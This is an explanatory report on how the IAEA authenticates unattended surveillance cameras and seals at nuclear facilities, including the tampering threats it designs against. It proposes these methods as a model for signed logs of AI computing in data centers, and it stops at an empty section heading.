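# Authenticated unattended monitoring in IAEA safeguards as a model for logging AI workloads in data centers

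## How the IAEA monitors nuclear sites when no inspector is there

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not use their civilian nuclear material and plants to make weapons, through measures called safeguards. Inspectors do part of this work in person. For the rest, they rely on seals, cameras and radiation sensors that they leave in buildings controlled by the state they are checking. The agency calls this unattended monitoring. The instruments record data while no inspector is present and attach a cryptographic tag or signature, so that inspectors can later tell whether anyone has altered a record. Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would place similar equipment in data centers to keep signed records of what the computers do.

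The IAEA relies on instruments partly because its inspectors have so many sites to cover. In its annual report for 2024, the agency counted 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards and 14,777 days of verification in the field, an average of fewer than eleven days per location. Its resources are also limited. For 2023, it reported a regular safeguards budget of €162 million, another €28 million in extra contributions, and a safeguards staff of 848.

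Every case involves three parties. The host state is the state where the monitored facility is located and whose compliance is in question. The operator is the company or agency that runs the facility. The verifier is the body that checks compliance, which is the IAEA in the nuclear cases.

### What the state declares and what the agency may install

Most states under safeguards have an agreement that follows a model text from the early 1970s, information circular INFCIRC/153. These comprehensive agreements implement the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons accept checks on all their nuclear material. The state first reports all the material it holds, then reports changes as they happen. It also gives the agency design information for its facilities. A declaration is a statement by the state or the operator of what it holds or did.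 Much of the agency's work is checking declarations against its own evidence.

Paragraph 7 of the model text obliges the state to run a national system to account for and control nuclear material, and has the IAEA verify that system's findings, partly through independent measurements. Paragraph 31 requires the agency to "make full use" of the state's system and to avoid duplicating it unnecessarily. The IAEA therefore audits the state's records instead of building a separate set from nothing. This saves effort, but the agency must be able to show that the records it relies on are accurate. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a presentation from the US weapons laboratory Sandia and the IAEA, cites the two paragraphs as a reason for sharing instruments with states and operators. The first reason it gives against sharing is that outsiders may come to doubt the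 independence of the agency's conclusions.

Under the model agreement, the IAEA is expected to use its own measuring and surveillance instruments and apply its own seals. Whether it can install equipment or seals at a site depends on what it and the host state have agreed in subsidiary arrangements, the detailed documents beneath each agreement. The host state therefore knows about the instruments and has agreed to have them there.

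States have accepted different terms. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 182 of them had comprehensive agreements. Of those 182, 137 also had an additional protocol in force. This supplement, which dates from 1997, gives the agency more information and access to more places. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover only specified items. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary agreements, under which the agency applies safeguards in selected facilities.

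The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for 75 states. For 92 others with comprehensive agreements, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. A camera in a declared building provides evidence about that building but cannot reveal a second plant that the state never declared. To detect undeclared plants, the agency depends on other methods, such as satellite images, environmental samples and visits under the additional protocol.

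### How much material, and how soon

Under the model agreement, safeguards aim for the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. The agency had to define both "significant" and "timely" numerically.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The material under safeguards at the end of 2024 amounted to 240,530 significant quantities.

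The timeliness goals are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium could go into a weapon with little further work, so the agency aims to detect a diversion within about one month. A state would first have to chemically separate plutonium from spent fuel, so the goal for that material is three months. Low-enriched and natural uranium would need further enrichment or time in a reactor, so the goal is one year. The agency may relax these goals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

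These intervals determine how often the IAEA must carry out checks. With no instruments on site, a one-month goal would require an inspector to measure the stock again every month. With instruments, the inspector can check that a seal is intact and review the images, which takes far less time and leaves the stock undisturbed. A camera must take pictures at intervals shorter than the time needed to remove material, and its memory and batteries must outlast the gap between visits.

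The agency also varies its effort from state to state. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each technically possible route to weapon material, and sort the routes into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. The legal basis is paragraph 6(c) of INFCIRC/153, under which the agency is to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material readily usable in weapons and minimize its checks on everything else.

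### One spent-fuel pond

At a pressurized-water reactor, for example, used fuel assemblies cool under several meters of water in a pond beside the reactor. Each assembly holds roughly four or five kilograms of plutonium, so two missing assemblies would amount to about one significant quantity.

The work begins with accounting, which in the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) is the basic verification measure. The operator declares how many assemblies are in the pond. An inspector counts them and checks for Cherenkov light, the faint glow that intensely radioactive fuel produces in water and that an inert dummy would not. Counting finds missing items. To find an assembly from which someone has taken some of the fuel, the inspector needs finer radiation measurements. (At plants that handle powders and liquids the agency also sends samples to a laboratory, because there a state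 could skim off a little at a time.)

After an inspector leaves, the count of nuclear material becomes less reliable. The IAEA therefore uses seals, barriers and cameras, known as containment and surveillance, to show whether anyone has moved or touched the material. A camera above a spent fuel pond takes a picture every few minutes, so a crane doesn't have time to lower a heavy transport cask into the water, load it and lift it out between pictures. Seals go on hatches and gates that should stay shut between refuelings. Radiation sensors along the transfer route detect spent fuel as it passes, and two sensors in sequence show which way it went.

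None of these would be enough alone. The camera shows a cask leaving but not what is in it. An intact seal proves only that one route stayed closed. The radiation sensor detects that something very radioactive passed but does not identify the assembly. The agency therefore relies on these records matching the operator's declaration. If the operator has declared one shipment in the past three months, the images should show one cask, on the declared day, and the sensors should show fuel moving only on that day. If everything agrees and the seals are intact, the inspector can subtract the declared shipment from the old count and accept the result.

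Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record that lets the verifier rely on an earlier check without repeating it. A gap of a few hours can undo months of good data. If the lights fail one night and no other instrument covers the route, the inspector has to return and verify the fuel in the pond again. That is inconvenient, but a recount becomes much harder once the operator has moved the fuel into closed dry-storage casks, where nobody can see it, so the IAEA may put two independent systems on such stores. In the year to June 2025, it approved such a dual system at a dry store in Brazil.

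Reliability therefore matters a great deal, and the agency's record looks good. For the same year, the IAEA put the availability of its digital surveillance, radiation-measuring, unattended monitoring and electronic seal systems above 99.9 percent. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. The figure covers only breakdowns and doesn't measure whether a determined state could fool a system that was working normally.

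### Two meanings of authentication

That problem is one of authentication, a word with two meanings in this field. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) distinguish between them in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*.

Data authentication uses cryptography to confirm which device produced a record, when, and that nobody has changed it since. The device computes a tag or signature from each record and a key it holds, and the verifier checks that tag or signature with a matching key. Equipment authentication means inspecting the device itself to make sure that nobody has altered or replaced it.

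A monitoring camera needs both signed data and protection against physical tampering. If someone cuts the cable between the camera's lens unit and its signing chip and feeds in old footage, the camera will put valid signatures on false images. If the camera is intact but sends unsigned images over the plant's network, the operator can swap them on the way, and an inspector who takes the camera apart will find nothing wrong.

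The equipment that needs physical protection depends on where the data are signed. Data can be manipulated before signing, so the sensor, the cable carrying unsigned data and the stored keys must all sit inside a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing built so that opening or altering it leaves evidence or triggers a recorded alarm. After signing, the signature protects the data, so the cable carrying them needs no guarding. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation where signed data travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers.

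The three authors also describe a system whose designers put the signing point in the wrong place. Long cables connected the sensors to the electronics that digitized their output, and the builders had laid them without tamper-indicating conduit. The plant later had to retrofit several hundred meters of conduit, with sealed junction boxes. Inspectors have to examine all such surfaces, sometimes from scaffolding and always with an escort from the plant. The authors propose signing data as close to the sensor as possible and using enclosures that actively detect intrusion, so that inspectors need to examine them only when something looks wrong.

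All this takes the operator's time and money, but authenticated records can also help an honest operator answer suspicion. Without authentication, a data error can look like diversion, and the operator may have no way to show that it isn't.

### The adversary the IAEA assumes

How strong the enclosures and keys must be depends on who might attack them. Tolk and colleagues assume the attacker is the facility's operator, supported by the host nation. Tolk and Zendel call this the "National Level Threat" and list many abilities it would have.

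The adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys. It can probably get a copy of the device to practice on. It has plenty of time and complete physical access to everything outside the tamper-indicating enclosures, including all the cables. It can draw on a nation's computing power, on expert cryptographers and on undisclosed software flaws. If it damages an enclosure while breaking in, it can make an exact replacement.

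The security of a monitoring device has to rest on its keys and the enclosure around them, because keeping the design secret provides no protection. Before the IAEA approves a device, IAEA experts or an outside party must search for ways to defeat it, a step known as vulnerability assessment. Designers also have to account for small information leaks. If a motion sensor triggers a camera, for example, they have to disguise the trigger signal, or an adversary could learn how slowly a person must move to avoid setting off the sensor.

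Neither kind of authentication protects against one item on the list, a change to the scene in front of the instrument. If the adversary brings in shielding or an extra radiation source, an untouched detector can accurately measure the staged scene and sign the reading. To detect this, the agency has to compare the instruments' readings with one another and with its inspectors' own measurements, as at the pond.

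Partners often resent being treated as the enemy. According to Tolk and Zendel, they ask why the agency does not trust them, and the answer is that the trust they want would usually let them alter the equipment or the data. Tolk and Zendel also write that when people ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment, the only valid answer without adequate safeguards against tampering is "I don't know". The list is a design assumption and does not prove that any particular device would survive such an attacker. It also covers only cheating in secret, and no enclosure can prevent a host state from openly ordering the cameras removed.

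### The size of the system

By its own count, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use at 231 facilities in 33 states at the end of 2024. It also shared 411 cameras that belong to state or regional authorities. It had 180 unattended monitoring systems at 64 facilities or regional offices. At 167 facilities in 32 states, instrument data could be sent remotely to IAEA offices, so inspectors did not need to collect it on site.

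Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals for 2025, based on a video the IAEA showed at a symposium in November 2026.

| | 2009 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 1,133 | 1,376 | 1,359 | nearly 1,400 |
| Seals verified in the year | about 28,200 | 26,000 | about 25,800 | more than 24,000 |
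| Facilities sending data remotely | – | 165 | 167 | – |

The system is mature, grows slowly and is quite concentrated. Cameras are installed at about a sixth of the places under safeguards, and about an eighth of those places send data remotely. This concentration fits the rule of putting effort where the material is closest to weapon use. In June 2025 the safeguards department had some 55,600 pieces of equipment and other items on its register, which had cost it more than €259 million.

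### The counterpart for AI

Under the AI proposals, a verifier would monitor computing instead of nuclear fuel. The proposals build on attestation, in which hardware produces signed evidence of its identity and the software it is running. A device that can be checked this way would produce an attested log, which is a sequence of signed records of computing activity. An entry might give the time, the chips involved, the amount of computation and a digital fingerprint of the program. The operator would declare what the data center had been doing, and the verifier would compare the declaration with the log.

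In nuclear safeguards terms, signing the log entries is data authentication. Attestation provides part of equipment authentication because it identifies the device and its software, but someone still has to establish that nobody has opened the device or rewired its inputs. The question is whether a verifier could rely on such a log in a building that the operator and the host state control, against an adversary as capable as the one the IAEA assumes, and how many of the methods that work at a spent-fuel pond would also work in a data center.

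## The sealed surveillance camera

Most safeguards cameras above spent-fuel ponds are now part of the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS). The IAEA spent more than five years developing it with other inspectorates, national support programs and commercial suppliers (Hadfi 2014, *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*). Its camera module, the DCM-C5, makes dated, signed records for months at a time, which is much of what the AI proposals would require of a logging device.

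### From the lens to the inspector

The camera module photographs the pond hall with a five-megapixel sensor. It can take up to one picture per second, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012). It can also record up to four fields of view at once, so one camera with a fisheye lens can sometimes replace several older ones.

Before a picture leaves the housing, the module signs it, encrypts it, and stores the result on a memory card that is also inside the housing. Someone who tapped the outgoing cable could not read the data.

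The cable leads to a sealed equipment rack, which can be in a more convenient part of the plant. In the rack, each camera has its own interface unit, which collects the pictures and the camera's state-of-health data (reports on its power, faults and tamper sensors). The unit saves one copy to its own memory card and sends another to a pair of mirrored solid-state drives. With the copy on the camera's card, each picture is stored in four places. The camera and the rack have separate backup batteries, so a power cut at the plant does not immediately stop the recording.

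The rack needs protection mainly against data loss. Someone who broke into it could destroy three of the four copies but could not forge a picture, because the signing key never leaves the camera.

An inspector collects the data during a visit or, where the host state allows it, the system sends them to the IAEA's offices. Review software decrypts each picture, checks its signature, reads the state-of-health data and displays the pictures in order. If someone deletes a picture, the signatures on the others remain valid, but the reviewer can detect the gap from the signed times. For example, if the camera should take a picture every five minutes and the times jump by fifteen, two pictures are missing.

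### Three cryptographic layers

Three layers of cryptography protect the NGSS's data, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine. Specifications from Sandia National Laboratories suggest what the layers are.

The camera signs each picture with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the picture is authentic but cannot forge one. Stored pictures are encrypted to keep them confidential, which matters to both the operator and the IAEA because the pictures show the inside of a nuclear plant. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that secures ordinary websites, protects the connection between the camera and the rack. It lets the two devices confirm each other's identity before they exchange data, and it lets the camera reject commands from unknown devices.

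The camera signs each picture before encryption, so the signature applies to the readable version. A partner who receives a decrypted copy can still check where it came from.

All of this depends on who vouches for the keys. A certificate is a small file that links a public key to its owner and is signed by a trusted authority. In the NGSS, that authority is the inspectorate, so an operator who installed another camera of the same model could not obtain a valid certificate for it. A camera stores up to seven certificates: one for signing pictures, an optional one for the connection, one that identifies the trusted authority, and up to four for encrypting the separate views.

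The camera also limits what different users can do. Changing its settings requires a certificate and a password. A client with the lowest level of access receives only encrypted data, which is enough for a device that merely stores pictures.

### The housing and the keys

The NGSS also has several layers of physical protection, some passive and some active, according to Fournier.

Passive measures leave evidence of tampering for an inspector to find later. Examples are seals on the housing and special paint that shows marks if someone cuts or opens the surface. These measures need no power, but they don't alert anyone when the tampering happens.

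Active measures respond during an intrusion. The camera's secure core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys. If someone opens the protected housing, the camera destroys its keys. A master key encrypts all the other private keys in the camera, so erasing the master key would be enough to make the rest useless.

Once the keys are gone, the camera can no longer produce a valid signature. An intruder can still stop the recording, but cannot produce new pictures that pass the inspector's check, even with a working sensor and an exact replacement for the housing. Pictures taken before the intrusion remain valid, because the inspector checks them with the public key.

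If a fault triggered the mechanism, the IAEA would lose the camera's evidence just as it would after an attack, and might have to verify the fuel again. A designer therefore has to make the sensors in the housing sensitive enough to catch a careful intruder but not so sensitive that vibration or heat sets them off.

Putting the sensor inside the core keeps the unsigned signal in protected space, so it never travels over a vulnerable cable between the lens unit and the signing chip. This design also makes maintenance easier. The IAEA explains that third parties can install or replace other parts of the camera without compromising the authenticity of its data. For example, a plant technician could change a power supply, and inspectors would not have to treat the whole camera as suspect.

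In some places this arrangement is impossible. Radiation inside a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, can ruin digital electronics, so the IAEA may put a simple analog camera head inside and the signing module elsewhere. The cable between them then carries unsigned video. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) reports tests of two additional checks. In the first, a commercial chip monitors the wiring for changes in real time, which could save the cost of special tamper-indicating conduit. The second uses the faint noise pattern, unique to each image sensor, that the sensor leaves in its pictures. Software can compare this pattern with the one in earlier pictures to see whether they came from the same device. The preliminary results were promising, but both checks were still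 under evaluation.

### What changed from the DCM-14

The IAEA's surveillance cameras first used film, then videotape. The next generation was digital and was built around a module called the DCM-14, which digitized the signal from a standard video camera. The module could authenticate, encrypt, compress and store the pictures, and detect changes in the scene. The agency had repeatedly looked for a commercial alternative but found nothing secure enough that could run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions. Adapting the products that came close would have been expensive.

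The IAEA replaced the DCM-14 mainly because systems based on it were approaching the end of their expected life. It also used the replacement to redesign the security. The protected core and public-key signatures were meant to let the agency share a camera with a state or another inspectorate without adding further measures against tampering. The new system takes color pictures at higher resolution, stores them on solid-state media and has modules that a technician can swap on site. Its interface units also accept the old cameras, so the agency did not have to replace everything at a site at once.

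Even so, the change took much longer than planned. In 2011 the IAEA expected to make the change between 2012 and 2020. Hadfi wrote in 2014 that the new system would replace more than 1,200 cameras within four or five years. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that it had "almost completed" the move to cameras based on the DCM-C5 and another module, the DCM-A1.

By then the design was no longer new. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, date the technology to about 2007 and its first field use to 2010. They expected that it would become obsolete, that the agency would need new cameras from 2025 onward, and that each new system would run for at least ten years after installation. The old replacement program was therefore still finishing when they had expected the next one to begin.

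### How often to take a picture

The IAEA requires at least two pictures of any removal, because a single picture would show that a cask is out of place but not which way it is going. An interval between pictures just shorter than the fastest possible removal would guarantee only one.

If removing a fuel cask takes at least 20 minutes and the camera takes a picture every five minutes, at least four pictures will show the removal. In general, if a movement lasts *T* minutes and the interval is *d* minutes, the camera will record at least *T*/*d* pictures of it, rounded down to a whole number. This minimum holds whenever the movement starts, so an operator who knows the exact schedule cannot use it to get below the minimum.

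| Interval | Pictures guaranteed during a 20-minute removal | Pictures per camera in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 | 129,600 |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 25,920 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 12,960 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 8,640 |
| 25 minutes | 0 | 5,184 |

A ten-minute interval would just meet the two-picture rule, but if one picture were lost or too dark, the inspector might not be able to tell the direction of movement. With a five-minute interval, the camera could lose two pictures and still meet the rule.

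The removal time used in the calculation has to be the fastest physically possible, even if the operator's crew normally takes an hour. It also has to count only the time the cask spends in the camera's view. If the whole job takes 20 minutes but the cask crosses the view in six, a five-minute interval guarantees only one picture. The agency would then need a shorter interval or another camera.

According to Fournier, the intervals between pictures range from one second to ten minutes or more. Cameras in enrichment plants take pictures more often than cameras at storage sites, where moving anything heavy requires setting up a crane. The IAEA prefers still pictures to continuous film because they use less battery power and are easier to process and analyze.

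Short intervals also fill storage and create work for reviewers. At one picture per second, a camera would take almost 7.8 million pictures in 90 days. One of the older DCM-14 units held up to 150,000 pictures on its card, enough for about 17 months at five-minute intervals but less than two days at one picture per second.

A camera can also take extra pictures when the scene changes or when it receives a signal from another device, such as an electronic seal that someone has opened. This lets the agency keep a moderate interval between regular pictures and still get one at the moment of interest. The camera needs light, so the IAEA developed a battery-powered LED lamp as a backup for the plant's own lighting.

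### An authentic record and a true scene

Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues explain in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that signing begins at the camera, so a valid signature does not rule out tampering with the scene in front of the lens.

Better cryptography would not help, because it can protect the image only after the sensor has turned light into data. A signed log from a data center would have a similar limit, so the verifier would need other evidence that the device was measuring the real workload.

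One remedy for cameras is overlapping views. The IAEA typically covers a storage area with two or more cameras, and it can place each one in view of another. Anyone who interfered with one camera's view would then risk being recorded by another, and any false scene would have to look consistent from several angles.

Two identical cameras may share a weakness, such as dependence on the same lights. Adding a different kind of sensor gives stronger evidence because it measures something different. A radiation detector does not need light, and a seal records an opening whether or not a camera can see it. When the IAEA puts two systems on material that is difficult to access, as at dry stores, it chooses devices that no single fault or method of tampering would defeat together. It might combine a seal with a camera, or use two kinds of surveillance equipment that rely on different techniques.

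A more direct remedy is scene interrogation, in which the verifier makes a small, unpredictable change to the scene and checks that it appears in the picture. A wall clock would be a crude version because its owner can set it to any time. Baldwin and colleagues propose shining spots of light into the scene instead and randomly varying their color, brightness, position and timing. The camera would take several pictures under different patterns of light and store the light settings with each picture. Software would then compare the pictures and look for the expected differences, which could be too faint for a person to notice.

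The team built a simplified version on a laboratory bench. They replaced the lens of a DCM-C5 with a relay lens that received its image from mirrors about two meters away, and lit a toolbox with light-emitting diodes in four colors. A single blue spot was visible to the naked eye even in a brightly lit room. They chose diodes over lasers because lasers can damage eyes and operators might refuse them. The light source can sit beside the camera, so nobody has to install extra equipment in a hazardous area.

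The experiment showed that the optics could work, but the researchers had not yet automated the analysis, synchronized the lights with the camera, or tested the method against a determined opponent. Even a finished version would show only that the camera was viewing a live scene, so the IAEA would still need its other instruments.

### How a device is approved

A camera can leave the factory with a weakness that no later inspection of its housing would reveal, so the IAEA examines new equipment before using it. *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, describes this process and considers where an adversary might interfere, from the first list of requirements to the disposal of the device.

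Many safeguards devices come from support programs, through which IAEA member states pay for and develop equipment for the agency. Once a prototype is mature enough, a team from a different support program carries out the vulnerability assessment, so the designers do not judge their own work. Meanwhile, field tests in working plants check whether prototypes are usable and whether they disrupt operations.

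The agency then decides whether to authorize the device for safeguards use. It checks that the device meets the users' requirements, that someone has assessed its security and expected reliability, that the documentation is ready and that inspectors will be trained. The agency also tests individual systems at headquarters before installation. For unattended systems this usually takes 90 days, about as long as they must run between inspectors' visits. A system that completes the test without failing is ready for field use.

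However, reliability testing does not detect hidden functions. A compromised device may work perfectly for 90 days. Haddal and colleagues warn that a successful test can create false confidence, and they recommend looking for counterfeit parts and for components that were not in the design.

Suppliers need checking for the same reason. Hadfi reports that the procurement of the NGSS included independent outside assessments of supplier reliability. These checks are especially important for the agency because few customers buy safeguards cameras, so an adversary who reaches the supply chain can be fairly sure where the product will go. With ordinary electronics, even the manufacturer may not know who will buy a particular unit.

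A safeguards device is also at more risk in the field than most equipment, whose owners normally control access to it. Haddal and colleagues therefore suggest measures that cover the device's whole life. Designers should leave out any wireless link or port that the device does not need, because an intruder may be able to reactivate a feature that is only disabled in software. On delivery, the recipient should check the software against a digital fingerprint obtained through a separate channel. The agency should keep custody of retired equipment until its controlled destruction, because an old device can reveal how its successors work. These recommendations are based on a general framework, and the researchers did not identify weaknesses in particular IAEA devices.

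They also recommend a new vulnerability assessment after every modification. This is sensible but slows security updates, and authorization can already take several years, during which cryptographic standards can change. Some of the connection options listed for the NGSS in 2012 used SHA-1, a method of computing digital fingerprints. By 2017, after researchers had produced two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, Haddal and colleagues advised against using it to check software. That attack does not directly break the keyed form of SHA-1 used in the camera's connection, but it shows how parts of an approved design can become outdated while the device is still in service.

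The host state may also want to examine the equipment. When the IAEA and Iran agreed on replacing cameras at a workshop in Karaj, the agency promised to provide a sample camera for Iranian security and judicial officials to analyze (Iran Watch, *IAEA and Iran Reach Agreement on Replacing Surveillance Cameras at Karaj Facility*). The agency's designers already assume that an adversary can get a copy of the equipment.

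### Automated review

Someone still has to look at the pictures. Xinhua reports nearly 1,400 cameras for 2025. If each took a picture every five minutes, together they would produce about 400,000 pictures a day, most of which would show nothing happening.

For more than two decades, inspectors reviewed the cameras' pictures with a program called GARS, written for the DCM-14. It could check signatures and detect changes between pictures, but it became difficult to maintain. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes its successor. The new program plays synchronized pictures from several old and new cameras, so an inspector can follow an object from one view to the next. It also has better motion detection and can save a partly completed review. Inspectors' feedback during acceptance tests indicated that it would significantly reduce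 review time.

Motion detection helps most in a storage area with little activity. In a busy area it also picks up workers, shadows and routine crane movements, and the inspector has to review them all. Deep-learning software, which learns to recognize objects from many example images, can be more selective and flag a fuel cask but not a person walking past.

By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorized deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. It has built the method into its new review software and plans to add another object-detection algorithm with support from the European Commission. The agency reports a substantial reduction in inspectors' review time but gives no figures for the reduction or for how often the software misses something.

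The two kinds of software are likely to make different mistakes. A motion detector that is too sensitive wastes an inspector's time, while an object detector that fails to recognize a cask may cause the inspector to miss the important picture. The original signed pictures remain available, so an inspector who finds a discrepancy in the seals, radiation data or operator's declaration can review the pictures again.

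## Electronic seals and their signing keys

A safeguards seal shows that someone has opened a container, but it does not keep anyone out. In *Material Sealing and Monitoring*, a Sandia presentation, Hymel (2014) writes, "Seals are not locks!" An operator with wire cutters could remove a seal in seconds, but should find it difficult to close the container again without an inspector noticing.

The IAEA leaves most of its seals in place for long periods, often months or years, so opening a seal must leave evidence that nobody can erase. The seal also needs an identity that nobody can copy, because otherwise the operator could cut it off and attach a new one of the same type.

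A seal shows tampering only at the opening it closes. If someone drills through the side of the container, the seal stays intact (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*), so inspectors must examine the container too. *Containment and Surveillance* (Richter, 2008) reports that the IAEA also re-measures a small random sample of the material it keeps under seals and cameras.

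Plant operators choose most of these containers, and the variety of designs makes them hard to check the same way. In 2024, inspectors used a laser mapping system to verify spent-fuel casks at a dry storage site in Canada. The IAEA can also install a laser curtain, which detects anyone or anything entering a defined area, instead of sealing each cask. Five facilities in four states had one at the end of 2024.

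### The metal cup and its replacement

The IAEA's standard seal is a coin-sized cup of copper and brass, adapted in the 1960s from a US Internal Revenue Service seal. Before a seal goes into the field, staff in Vienna scratch the inside, add solder and photograph the result. The inspector runs a wire through the container's closure, knots it inside the seal and snaps the seal's two parts together. Nobody should be able to separate the parts without damaging them.

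To check the seal, the inspector looks it over, cuts the wire and takes it back to headquarters. Staff there open the seal and compare the marks with the photograph. The inspector therefore leaves the plant without knowing whether the seal was the original, and has to attach a new one if the container must stay sealed.

Heidi Smartt of Sandia told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that a seal's materials cost perhaps a dollar, but that examining the returned seals takes about two staff. The examiners also rely on judgment when they handle each seal and look for anything worrying in its appearance.

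More than forty years after introducing the metal cup seal, the IAEA invited ideas for a seal that inspectors could check without breaking it. In 2020 it set out about 40 requirements. Enders, Baird and colleagues at the agency explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* that the design had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and be acceptable to partners who would share it.

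The Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) is made of aluminum and polycarbonate and has no battery or electronics. An inspector can attach it without tools. A handheld reader with a special lens and light then takes three reference photographs of the unique patterns etched into the seal's parts. On a later visit, the inspector takes new photographs and compares them with the originals. The reader also records who attached or checked the seal, where, and when, details the agency's staff used to track by hand.

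The photographs and the reader now need protection too. An adversary who could change the reference photographs might get a substitute seal accepted, no matter how hard the original was to copy.

The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, so checking them on site could save a lot of work. The agency planned to expand its use of the field verifiable passive seal (FVPS) from 2023, and by mid-2025 the FVPS was still gradually replacing the metal cup seal.

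### How a fiber-optic seal works

Unlike the metal cup and the FVPS, an electronic seal shows when someone opened it, because it monitors its own loop and keeps a log. Richter describes how this works in the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), which the IAEA began to use in 2006.

The inspector threads a fiber-optic cable through the container's closure and plugs both ends into the seal. A laser in the seal sends short pulses of light into one end of the cable, and while the loop is closed, a sensor at the other end detects each pulse immediately. If a pulse doesn't arrive, the seal records an opening with the date and time. When someone reconnects the cable, the seal records the closing.

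The sensor also checks for light while the laser is off, since any light then suggests that someone is feeding false pulses into the cable. The designers chose fiber because it is generally harder than electrical wire to tap, bypass or repair. They also chose a type with a very thin core, which a tamperer has to align more precisely.

The housing has two compartments. The outer one holds the batteries and connectors, so technicians can service them without opening the inner one, which holds the security-critical parts. A cut through the housing wall interrupts the light in its optical fibers, which reveals the tampering. The seal also measures its temperature and erases its keys before it gets cold enough for some memory chips to keep their contents for a long time without power. Otherwise, an intruder might freeze the seal, short the battery and read out the keys.

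The log has three parts. The first lists openings and closings of the seal's cable. The second lists logins, the creation of new keys and possible attacks, such as rejected requests from the network. The third records the seal's state of health, including battery use and the highest and lowest temperatures. An inspector reads the log with an ordinary laptop, which can collect data from up to 32 seals over one cable. The authentication tags show whether anyone has altered the records.

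Suppose the operator declares that a crew opened a cask on March 12 between 9:00 and noon. The log should show one opening and one closing within those hours, and a camera should show the crew at work. If the log also shows the loop open for 40 minutes on March 20, the IAEA knows which cask to verify again and which pictures to review, although the seal does not record what went in or out.

People can open and close the seal's loop repeatedly without tools. This lets plant staff seal a spent-fuel cask themselves while a camera records them, so an inspector doesn't have to be present.

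A working group of ESARDA, the European association for safeguards research, compared an older electronic seal called VACOSS with two passive seals, the metal cup and COBRA, for use on the lid of a spent-fuel cask. COBRA is a loop of many plastic fibers. When an inspector closes it, a blade cuts some of the fibers at random, and light shining through the rest makes a pattern that the inspector can photograph and check on site. Gonçalves, Funk and Richter report the scores from this comparison in *The ESARDA Working Group on Containment and Surveillance*.

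| | Metal cup | COBRA | VACOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of checking | Headquarters | On site | On site or remotely |
| Record of opening times | No | No | Yes |
| IAEA use around 2006 | 18,000 a year | 1,200 a year | 1,500 |
| Approximate price | $1 in materials | $100 | Up to a few thousand dollars for an electronic seal |
| ESARDA trial score | −1 | −1.5 | +4.5 |

The scores are a poor measure of security. Three of the seven published criteria were remote reading, a time stamp and state-of-health data, which only the electronic seal could offer. None of the seven concerned how hard a seal was to defeat. The group considered its method unfinished and had not worked out how to weigh factors such as cost and radiation exposure against each other. The metal cup was the only one of the three seals to meet the requirement for working in strong radiation.

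### From VACOSS to the AUAS

The Variable Coding Seal System (VACOSS) originated in work done in the 1970s at the Jülich research center in Germany. The IAEA began using it routinely in the early 1990s. The seal sent a pulse of light through its loop every 250 milliseconds and ran for 18 months on its batteries. Changing the batteries meant opening the housing, so the seal recorded each change as a tamper event.

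According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), VACOSS could store only ten dated openings and closings. In 1998 the IAEA asked for a successor that could store 1,000 events, each with a serial number. A reviewer can detect a deleted record from a missing serial number. A gap in the times would not be enough, because openings, unlike a camera's pictures, follow no schedule. The agency also wanted authentication with keys of at least 128 bits, preferably in public-private pairs.

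EOSS met the requirement on key length but not the preference. It authenticates its records with Triple DES, an older cipher that requires the seal and the IAEA to share a secret key. This simpler cryptography helped the seal run for about three years on its batteries.

The next model is the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). "Asymmetric" refers to cryptography with a public and a private key, so the name suggests that the seal uses the kind of cryptography the IAEA said it preferred in 1998. By the end of June 2025, the agency had installed the AUAS at eight facilities in four states, where it had started to replace EOSS. The agency finished designing a wireless version in 2024.

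### A shared secret and a key pair

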